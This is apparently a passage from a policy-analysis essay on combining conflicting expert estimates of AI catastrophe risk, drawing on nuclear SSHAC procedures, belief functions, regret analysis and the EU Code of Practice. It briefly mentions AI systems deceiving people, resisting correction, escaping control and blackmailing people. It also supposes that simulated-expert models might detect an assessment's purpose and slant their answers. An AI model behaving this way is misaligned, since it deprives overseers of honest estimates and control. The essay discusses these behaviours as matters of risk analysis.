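In most nuclear studies, the choice between the mean and the median has a fairly small effect. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared 30 of these studies and found that the shaking on the mean curve was usually 1.0 to 1.5 times that on the median curve, with many studies near 1.2. Given the typical slopes of these hazard curves, 20% more shaking corresponds to a yearly chance 1.3 to 1.9 times as high. With the two AI camps, the mean can be 84 times the median if the skeptics have slightly more than half the weight.

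With only two camps, other percentiles jump just as the median does. The 84th percentile is 20% if the concerned camp has more than 16% of the weight and 0.12% if it has less. A modeller can make the jump smaller by including each member's forecast separately, but the gap between the camps will still make the percentile unstable.

Both sides of the nuclear argument need precise weights. In *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Zanetti (2023) doubts that experts can supply them, quoting the philosophers Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, who ask why someone who struggles to give a precise probability would find it any easier to give a precise weight on that probability. Experts on hazard panels often describe models only in words, and someone else turns the words into numbers. Zanetti proposes that experts give nested ranges for the risk, with more confidence in the wider ones, and that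 the stakes determine which range to use.

An adviser might be fairly confident that the risk of an AI catastrophe is between 0.1% and 25%, and highly confident that it is between 0.001% and 60%. The narrower range might be enough for deciding on a research grant, while deciding whether to halt a whole industry would require the wider one. Matching the range to the decision avoids false precision, but it provides the least information for the most important decisions. A range from 0.001% to 60% is compatible with almost any policy until someone adds a rule for choosing.

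### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for CSET, makes a more radical proposal to ask experts for something other than a probability. In its example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in a star is 1/6. At least two sides don't, so its *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers represents your ignorance about the three unseen sides. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

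An expert on AI risk would divide 100% among evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. Ordinary probability has no separate share for ignorance, so anything that doesn't count for a catastrophe must count against it. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out I and calculates C ÷ (C + N).

Two camps with very different probabilities could then have the same belief. Lohn shows this with the camps' starting estimates from 2023, and the same method works for their final ones.

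| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.06% | 0.24% | 99.7% | 0.06% | 99.76% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.06% | 49.94% | 50% | 0.06% | 50.06% | 0.12% |

In this version, the camps agree about how strong the case *for* a catastrophe is but disagree about how much evidence there is against one and how much nobody knows. That would be useful to a funder because it suggests funding research on whether the reasons for optimism are sound. But these triplets are only one possibility. Lohn thinks the real camps probably differ in belief as well, given their different starting points. Nobody asked either group for a triplet, so we can't tell from their probabilities which description is right.

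Lohn warns that belief and plausibility can't be read as the lower and upper limits of a probability when an analyst combines conflicting sources, such as the two camps.

Suppose each camp claims no ignorance, so that the concerned triplet is 20%, 80% and 0%, and the skeptical one is 0.12%, 99.88% and 0%. Multiplying the two figures for catastrophe gives 0.024%, and multiplying the two figures against it gives 79.9%. The remaining 20.1% is conflict, which comes from combining one camp's evidence for catastrophe with the other's evidence against it. Dempster's rule, the traditional method, discards the conflict and scales up the rest to total 100%. Yager's rule moves the conflict into ignorance.

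The next table applies both rules under different assumptions about what each camp meant by the probability it didn't assign to a catastrophe. In the last row, the analyst treats each camp as 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance, as Lohn does in one example.

| What the rest of each camp's 100% means | Dempster: belief to plausibility | Yager: belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 20.1% to 100% | 20.1% to 100% |
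| Evidence against a catastrophe | 0.03% to 0.03% | 0.024% to 20.1% |
| Evidence against, but each camp is 30% reliable | 4.3% to 54% | 4.2% to 55% |

Under Dempster's rule, changing the interpretation raises the belief from 0.03% to 20.1%, a factor of nearly 700, larger than the split between the camps. Multiplying the camps' odds also gives 0.03%. Both rules assume that the sources are independent, but people who have spent eight weeks on the same arguments are not. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. If neither camp admits any ignorance, that gives 1.7%, the same as pooling their probabilities.

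The standard objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Lohn cites him when acknowledging that these methods can have paradoxical results. In Zadeh's example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible. Dempster's rule discards everything else as conflict, which makes the tumour certain in the combined result, although both doctors considered it very unlikely.

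Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that doctors who disagree so completely can't both be reliable, and that the analyst should allow for this. If each doctor is 90% reliable, the rule gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion and 1% to the tumour, which is much more sensible. But a small change in assumed reliability has cut the figure for the tumour from 100% to 1%, and nobody knows how reliable either AI camp is. Yager's rule avoids Zadeh's paradox by reporting almost total ignorance, which is safe but gives the patient little information.

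These objections don't defeat Lohn's practical recommendation, which is to keep asking experts for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. The added questions are meant to show what the probabilities are based on. A modeller can publish each camp's answers separately, without a combination rule. Lohn accepts that experts have less practice with such questions than with probabilities and that their answers may be no more accurate.

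### Two panels with the same question

Two human panels have already estimated the same quantity in AI risk research. In a study released in March 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from an AI system. Without AI, the chance was 25%. For each question, the experts saw one of five tasks from a standard security test and assumed it was the hardest the system could solve.

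Lorenz and Fritz later found that Panel B's estimates were consistently lower than Panel A's, by an average of 16.6 percentage points. That is a large gap relative to the 25% baseline. On one task, the human estimates ranged from 30% to 39%, which is 5 to 14 points above the baseline. Even a gap that looks modest can therefore mean a nearly threefold disagreement about how much the AI helps.

Either panel's result alone would have looked like the expert view. Reporting both shows that the answer depends heavily on who was on the panel. Both panels still expected a more capable AI system to make success more likely, so a regulator could rely on the direction of the effect but not on its size. The gap doesn't prove that experts fall into two camps, since different people can end up on different panels by chance.

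Lorenz and Fritz also put the questions to panels of simulated experts, using AI models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of Panel A's on average, while Claude Opus 4.1's were higher still. SaferAI's simulated experts had instead resembled the more conservative human experts. A simulated panel can therefore agree with either side, so it isn't a neutral way to settle a disagreement.

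A gap between panels can also come from the wording of a question. In a second comparison, on ransomware, simulated panels estimated much lower ransom payments than human experts did. They were briefed that 30% of victims pay, with a payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, one panel's answers came within 6% of the human median. A modeller should rule out this kind of misunderstanding before telling readers that experts disagree.

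### How little weight it takes to cross a threshold

Regulators often act when a risk passes a limit they have set in advance. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest this arrangement for AI, with developers modeling the risks, independent experts auditing the models, and regulators comparing the results with limits on what society will tolerate.

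Suppose the limit for an existential catastrophe is 1%. The concerned camp's estimate is far above it and the skeptics' is well below. The weighted average reaches 1% when the weight on the concerned camp is:

(1% − 0.12%) ÷ (20% − 0.12%) = 4.4%

A regulator who gives the concerned camp at least a 1 in 20 chance of being right should therefore treat the limit as crossed. Judging whether the chance is at least 1 in 20 is much easier than deciding whether the weight should be 40% or 60%, and it doesn't require an exact weight.

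The break-even weight depends on how the regulator summarises the two results.

| Summary of the two results | Weight on the concerned camp needed to pass 1% |
|---|---|
| Highest estimate | Any |
| Mean | 4.4% |
| 84th percentile | 16% |
| Logarithmic pool | 40% |
| Median | 50% |

The mean is more cautious here than a high percentile, even though the percentile sounds safer. If the concerned camp has 10% of the weight, the mean is 2.1% and the 84th percentile is only 0.12%.

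The break-even weight for the mean also depends on the threshold, rising to 25% for a limit of 5% and about 50% for a limit of 10%. Replacing the skeptical estimate of 0.12% with the lowest individual forecast, 0.0001%, raises the break-even weight for the 1% limit only from 4.4% to 5%. But if the concerned camp's estimate were 2.4%, the lowest forecast in that group, the break-even weight would be 39%. The calculation therefore depends mostly on whether the concerned camp's 20% estimate is credible, and an exaggerated estimate could push the average over the limit even if it were given very little weight.

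The calculation also won't persuade a consistent skeptic. Someone whose overall estimate is 0.12%, and who accepts that the risk would be 20% if the concerned camp were right, can give that camp at most a 0.6% chance of being right, far below 4.4%. Turning a forecast into a weight is still useful, because a skeptic can then consider whether they really think there is less than 1 chance in 160 that the people they have argued with for eight weeks are right.

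### Choosing between actions

A government can use a threshold only to decide whether to act. To choose between actions, it also has to consider what they cost and how well they work. In the next example, all the figures except the camps' probabilities are invented. A catastrophe costs 10,000 units. Mandatory testing costs 5 units and halves the risk, while a long pause in AI development costs 600 units and reduces it by 90%. Each expected loss includes the cost of the action.

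| Action | Expected loss, concerned | Expected loss, skeptical | Average, equal weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,000 | 12 | 1,006 | 1,200 |
| Mandatory testing | 1,005 | 11 | 508 | 205 |
| Long pause | 800 | 601 | 701 | 590 |

The usual approach is to minimise the average expected loss. With equal weights, that means testing, which remains the best choice until the concerned camp's weight rises above 74%. The government therefore needs to know only whether that weight is above 74%.

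Under a worst-case rule, a decision-maker assumes that the more alarming camp is right and chooses the action with the smallest loss in that case, which is the pause. The rule requires no weights, but the skeptics' view has no effect on the choice. Even if the concerned camp had only a 1% chance of being right, the decision-maker would still choose the pause, at an average loss of 603 compared with 21 for testing.

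Precautionary rules in environmental policy face a similar complaint. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, a paper in *Risk Analysis*, summarises the usual criticism that weak versions of the principle are trivial, since nobody thinks precautions require certainty, and strong versions are incoherent, since precautions can themselves do harm. The AI example has the same problem if a pause might let a less careful developer take the lead. Pausing would then have a catastrophic worst case too, so comparing only the worst cases couldn't separate the options.

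A robust choice is one that does reasonably well whichever camp is right. One way to find it is to calculate each action's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best action on the same camp's estimates. If the concerned camp is right, testing does 205 units worse than the pause. If the skeptics are right, testing is the best option and its regret is zero. Its largest regret is therefore 205, which is lower than the largest regret of any other action in the table. Choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest uses both camps' estimates without weighting them, although adding an option that nobody would choose can change the recommendation.

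Robust choice works here because testing is a good compromise. Without it, the government would have to choose between doing nothing, which is disastrous on one camp's figures, and a pause, which is very wasteful on the other's. The pause would have the lower average loss only if the concerned camp's weight were above about 33%, so the government would need some view about the weights, however uncertain.

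### When both camps would act

In the table, testing beats doing nothing on both camps' estimates, so a government can require it without deciding who is right. The skeptics' margin is small, at 11 against 12, but they would reject testing only if it cost more than 6 units.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that many of the 2023 skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that for skeptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to respond differently to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying than to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". If the second skeptic is right, the gap between the two groups' medians for this outcome (1% and 32%) may not matter much for policy.

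These comments come from only a few participants, and people can agree that a risk is too high while disagreeing about what to pay to reduce it. In the example, the concerned camp's estimate justifies spending up to 1,000 units on a measure that halves the risk, while the skeptics' estimate justifies only 6. The camps would therefore agree mostly on cheap measures, unless the loss is far greater than 10,000 units. If the loss were about 125 times greater, as it might be for someone who counts all future generations, the pause would be a better choice than testing even on the skeptics' estimate.

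The camps also have to agree that a measure works. Strict limits on automated factories might reassure a skeptic who thinks AI needs robots to threaten humanity, but they would do little to reassure someone who expects an AI system to bribe or blackmail people instead.

### Using several models for different decisions

In a workshop paper published in September 2026, Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among participants that AI risk needs several models, and that this is an advantage rather than a problem to solve. One reason is that a model built to show whether a risk has passed a threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard would reduce it most.

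They argue that agreement about rankings may matter more than accurate totals. Two models could produce very different figures for yearly damage and still rank two safeguards in the same order, which is often all a funder needs to know. The two human panels agreed in this way about AI capabilities.

Even camps that share a diagram won't always agree on rankings, though. The next table again uses the invented three-step chain, in which developers build a dangerous system, it escapes control and nobody stops it in time.

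| Measure | Risk left, concerned | Risk left, skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.120% |
| Halve the chance of building a dangerous system | 10% | 0.060% |
| Cut the chance of escape to 10% | 4% | 0.100% |
| Cut the chance that nobody stops it to 8% | 3.2% | 0.096% |

Both camps prefer better emergency response (last row) to better containment (the row above it). They disagree about halving the chance of a dangerous system, which is the best measure on the skeptics' figures and the worst on the concerned camp's. The skeptics already expect containment and emergency response to work well, so they see little to gain from improving them. Averaging the two columns would reproduce the concerned camp's ranking and hide the disagreement, which is a good reason to publish both results.

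Jackson and colleagues also say that different uses may need different kinds of estimate. A rough or low estimate can be enough for deciding which safeguards to fund first, but setting or enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound. Many current models may provide only a lower bound because they cover only a few of the possible scenarios. If such a model's estimate is 3% and the limit is 1%, the regulator knows that the risk is over the limit, assuming the model's numbers are sound. If the estimate is 0.5%, the omitted scenarios could still bring the total above 1%.

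A cautious rule that uses an upper bound avoids arguments about weights but creates new ones about which high estimates are credible enough to count. The concerned camp's median was 20%, for example, but one member said 55%.

### Can readers just pick the number they like?

The main objection to a split report is that a company opposed to regulation can quote 0.12% and a campaigner can quote 20%, both citing the same model. Readers may also take two numbers printed side by side to mean that the two camps are equally credible, even if the modeller thinks one camp is probably wrong.

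This objection is serious, but reporting a single number doesn't remove the choice. Someone still had to pick a pooling formula, and most readers won't know that another formula would have given a very different number. A split report at least makes the selection easy to spot.

A regulator can make it harder for people to pick the result they prefer by announcing the threshold and the rule for combining results before anyone runs the model. If the rule uses the mean, a company can't later insist on the median because it is lower. Some people will dislike whichever rule the regulator chooses, but they can argue about it before they know whom it favours.

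The modeller can help by reporting the break-even weight next to the two results, along with any measures that both camps' figures support. An official who quotes only 0.12% against a 1% limit then implies that the concerned camp has less than a 4.4% chance of being right, and others can ask the official to justify that.

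## Would the nuclear procedure work for AI risk?

Nobody appears to have used the SSHAC process to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, opponents had to explain each other's views, but each still gave a personal forecast. In SSHAC terms, they all remained proponents, and nobody had the job of weighing both sides. A study that gave some experts this job could reveal something new, although AI forecasters lack several things that earthquake analysts rely on.

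### An illustrative study of the AI split

In this hypothetical example, a government commissions a study to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. It chooses Level 4 so that any disagreement among the six evaluators will show up in their separate logic trees. A facilitator, acting as the integrator, leads their discussions and combines their trees. Five peer reviewers follow the work from the start.

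The study takes up the four issues that divided the camps in 2023.

| Issue | Possible proponents | Evidence from resource experts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of capability growth | Co-authors of *AI 2027* and of *AI as Normal Technology* | Test results over time, spending on computing, how fast businesses adopt AI |
| Goals of AI systems | Alignment researchers who expect dangerous goals, and machine-learning researchers who don't | Experiments in which AI systems deceive people or resist correction |
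| Difficulty of causing extinction | People who think an advanced AI could do it, and disaster specialists who expect survivors | Death rates in past pandemics, the state of robotics |
| Society's response | Policy specialists who expect timely regulation, and others who expect a race between companies | How governments reacted to earlier technologies and to AI incidents |

Keeping to four issues limits the work, because the evaluators also have to judge how the issues in each pair depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Four issues make six pairs, and ten would make 45.

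Before the first workshop, the organisers would define the catastrophe and each step leading to it in writing. The first workshop would produce a shared database and a list of missing evidence, some of which the sponsor could pay researchers to collect. The second would produce a written account of each proponent's model, including its assumptions and the weaknesses exposed by questioning. Each evaluator would then draw a preliminary tree, and the third workshop would show which branches most affect the result. At the end, the government would receive six final trees, a combined distribution, the reasons for every weight, and a letter from the reviewers.

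Suppose each evaluator's tree reduces to a single weight on the concerned view, and that these weights are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. With the camps' medians of 20% and 0.12%, the evaluators' estimates range from 2.1% to 12%, with an average of 7.1%. The highest estimate is about six times the lowest, while the concerned camp's median is about 170 times the other camp's.

But the evaluators might also split. If three of them give the concerned view a weight of 1% and three give it 90%, their estimates are 0.3% and 18%, and the average is 9.2%. The government would have paid a lot for a number close to the 10% that anyone can get by averaging the two camps' estimates, though it would have learned that even people whose job was to weigh both sides couldn't agree.

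### What earthquake analysts have that AI forecasters lack

| | Earthquake hazard | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the model | One formula that nearly everyone uses | Camps disagree about which steps are necessary |
| Record | Catalogues of past earthquakes, most of them small | No catastrophes, and few well-documented near misses |
| Quantity to estimate | Yearly chance of shaking above a given strength at one site | Several possible outcomes and deadlines |
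| Effect of the forecast | None on the earthquake | Could change what companies and governments do |
| How fast the subject changes | Usually slowly | New AI systems several times a year |

Seismologists' disagreements mostly fit inside a shared calculation. Two ground-motion models may give very different results, but an analyst can use either one in the same hazard formula. AI risk has no such formula. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers grow AI systems from data and computing power, without a complete blueprint of the result. So analysts can't list the parts and ask how each might fail, the way they can for a nuclear plant. Level 4 helps a little, since evaluators can draw trees with different steps as long as they all end in the same outcome.

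The lack of a record is harder to overcome. Seismologists can use the Gutenberg-Richter relationship to estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the many small ones. Nobody has established a similar relationship between minor AI incidents and catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual steps of a risk model instead. For example, researchers could give novice hackers an AI system, measure how much better they do at a set challenge, and compare the result with the risk model's estimate. This would help assess misuse risks, but it would hardly test whether society can control AI systems far more capable than people.

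Seismologists also agree on what they are estimating. In AI, how much experts disagree depends on the question. The two camps of 2023 gave very different estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, but similar estimates of the risk of severe harm within 1,000 years.

Publishing a forecast of AI risk can also change the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and they act only if the published estimate is above 10%. Publishing 20% would then lower the risk to 5%, while publishing 5% would leave it at 20%. In this example, any single estimate would be wrong once published. Publishing a seismic hazard curve may lead engineers to strengthen a power station, but it doesn't change how hard the ground will shake.

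The experts could publish a separate estimate for each policy, which would be more useful to a government. But to get an overall probability, they would still have to estimate how likely each policy is, and society's response is one of the four issues they dispute.

The pace of AI development is also a practical problem. The NRC expects the results of a Level 3 or 4 study to stay stable for a reasonable time, unless something like an unexpectedly large earthquake forces a review. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought the release of a much more capable AI system could be a reason to update a risk model. Such a release could easily happen between a study's first and third workshops.

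The NRC was cautious about extending the process beyond earthquakes. In its 2018 guidance, it said the method can suit other natural hazards, such as tsunamis and volcanic eruptions, but that specialists had too little experience to write detailed instructions for them. Applying the method to AI risk would be a much bigger step, because those hazards at least share a basic structure of source, path and site with earthquakes.

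### Where the comparison holds

In both fields, the feared events are rare and the stakes are high, so decision makers can't wait for a long record of them. There are also few suitable experts. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that people who know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well are even scarcer than specialists in that field alone. When there are so few experts, the result can change because one joins or leaves. Having evaluators consider every model reduces that effect.

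In both fields, a few high estimates can also dominate the average, so whoever sets the weight on the most alarming view largely determines the result. Written reasons for that weight would be as valuable in AI as they are in earthquake studies.

The NRC warns evaluators about mental habits that could easily affect both AI camps. One is overestimating an event's likelihood because there is a good story about it, which is a risk with detailed scenarios of AI takeover. Another is staying too close to a familiar starting point, as a skeptic might do with the slow pace of past change. The NRC also advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because people become reluctant to revise something they have worked hard on. That precaution comes too late for AI experts who have defended a number in public for years.

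A better procedure would probably narrow the disagreement about AI risk less than it narrowed the gap between the two earthquake studies, because the AI camps had already spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments. It could still uncover missing models and correlated estimates.

### Who could be an impartial evaluator?

Many of the people who know most about AI risk work for AI companies or depend on funding from foundations that worry about it. Others have built their reputations on a particular view of the risk. Some probably chose their careers because of what they already believed, so paying them from a neutral source wouldn't make them impartial.

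Nuclear studies have conflicts of interest as well, since the utility that needs a licence usually pays for the study. The NRC therefore limits the utility's role. The utility specifies what the study must deliver. After that, it can change the schedule or the deliverables, answer questions and watch the workshops, but it mustn't interfere in any other way. A conflict of interest doesn't automatically disqualify a participant. The NRC also advises against letting one organisation dominate the team, and peer reviewers serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Outside proponents can argue for their own models but don't set the weights.

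An AI study could copy all these rules. They would work well against a company that wanted a convenient answer, but less well in a field where most experts have already taken sides.

Generalist forecasters may not be neutral, since nine of the 11 skeptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters. Specialists from neighbouring fields, such as reliability engineering or epidemiology, have less at stake, though they would need time to learn about AI. A mixed panel could also include members of both camps who have shown that they can criticise their own side. Nuclear studies offer some support for this option, because a few of their experts proposed dropping their own models.

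Choosing evaluators for their open minds can partly decide the answer. If the organisers reject everyone who gives either camp less than a 10% chance of being right, no evaluator's estimate can fall outside the range from 2.1% to 18%, however strong the evidence for one side. That rule would also exclude any consistent skeptic, who can give the concerned camp at most a 0.6% chance. It would be better to choose people for how well they can explain and criticise both cases, then publish the weights they gave before and after the workshops. Readers could then see whether the process had changed anyone's mind or the organisers had just recruited moderates.

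### European rules require a model but don't choose a method

A US nuclear operator knows what kind of study the regulator wants and how the regulator will handle it. NRC staff can observe the workshops. After the peer reviewers sign off, the NRC can accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it. The NRC says it is highly unlikely to reject a properly conducted study and would need significant justification to do so.

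The European Union has the closest thing to this for AI. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published in July 2025. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while xAI has signed only the part on safety and security.

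That part, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced AI models. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to model how the harm could happen, and then estimate its probability and severity. The Code doesn't specify these methods. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

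The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. But Jackson and colleagues note that experts haven't agreed on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that the wider field lacks a stable scientific consensus and warn that some new safety practices may undermine established ones. Two companies could therefore use very different methods and both argue that they comply.

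The Code's rules on modelling and estimation don't cover what to do when experts disagree. A company could consult one camp, average both, or use no expert panel, since panels are only one of several suggested sources of information. Disagreement could still affect the safety margin, which must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, including the accuracy of similar past assessments. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four named risks, it must base these criteria on what the AI model can do, and can leave out probabilities. It then justifies its decision to the EU's AI Office before release. A company could do all this without deciding how much weight either camp deserves.

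The Code also requires independent outside evaluators for some tests. Evaluators count as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free from its control. This is a reasonable safeguard against pressure from the company, but it doesn't exclude people committed to one side of the debate. A campaigner for a pause in AI development and the author of a book dismissing the danger could both qualify.

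Touzet and colleagues' proposal for audited risk models would be closer to the nuclear arrangement, because regulators would require the modelling. They describe this as one option and say policymakers still have to decide who models, who audits and which international bodies set the standards. They compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees would let an AI regulator avoid some arguments about weights, but today's AI systems are too opaque for developers to give strong guarantees.

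### What researchers have proposed or tried for AI

By late 2026, researchers had proposed several ways to improve AI risk models and tried a few of them. Some would make lasting disagreement among experts easier to see, but none provides a convincing way to weight the competing views.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop saw the appeal of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together results from independently built models, but they also knew its weaknesses. The panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to play down the danger of AI. A body that must agree on one text may also obscure a disagreement it can't resolve, so it would represent the camps better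 if its rules required a separate result for each.

Some workshop participants thought developers should build the basic risk models and outsiders should then challenge or extend them. A widely recognised problem was that an organisation might advise a developer and later audit that developer's work. Independent auditors could find errors and show which inputs most affect the result. They could also confirm that each camp's number follows from its assumptions, but this wouldn't show which assumptions are true.

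A large survey can at least measure how widely experts disagree. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 types of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society.

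On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if governments and organisations take no new measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12% if governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The researchers described those efforts only briefly, so different experts may have had different policies in mind.

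These averages are equal-weight linear pools, which can hide a split among the experts. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% average (16.9% to 26.4%) shows how precisely the study measured that average, not how far apart the experts were. If half of a 60-person panel said 40% and the other half said 3%, the average would be 21.5% and the interval would be almost the same.

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes are, and that their method exposes these disagreements without resolving them. They suggest adversarial collaboration as a possible next step. The 2023 study had already tried that on AI risk and barely changed either camp's views, so a SSHAC-style study with separate evaluators would be more informative.

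The survey also had a recruitment problem that any AI panel would face. Experts could nominate themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers may worry more about AI than other experts do. Their answers were anonymous, which protected them from pressure by employers or senior colleagues but also prevents readers from checking whether someone's job might have influenced an answer. SSHAC studies instead require experts to defend their assessments in front of others.

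AI-simulated panels avoid the cost of recruiting people, but Jackson and colleagues warn that they are circular, since the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. More capable systems might detect the purpose of the assessment and slant their answers. Their estimates also reflect their training, so the weight they give each camp could depend on how much that camp has written. Policymakers may also trust them less than people, even if they forecast equally well. In a SSHAC-style study, they could still help find evidence or models that the human evaluators had missed, as long as people set the weights.
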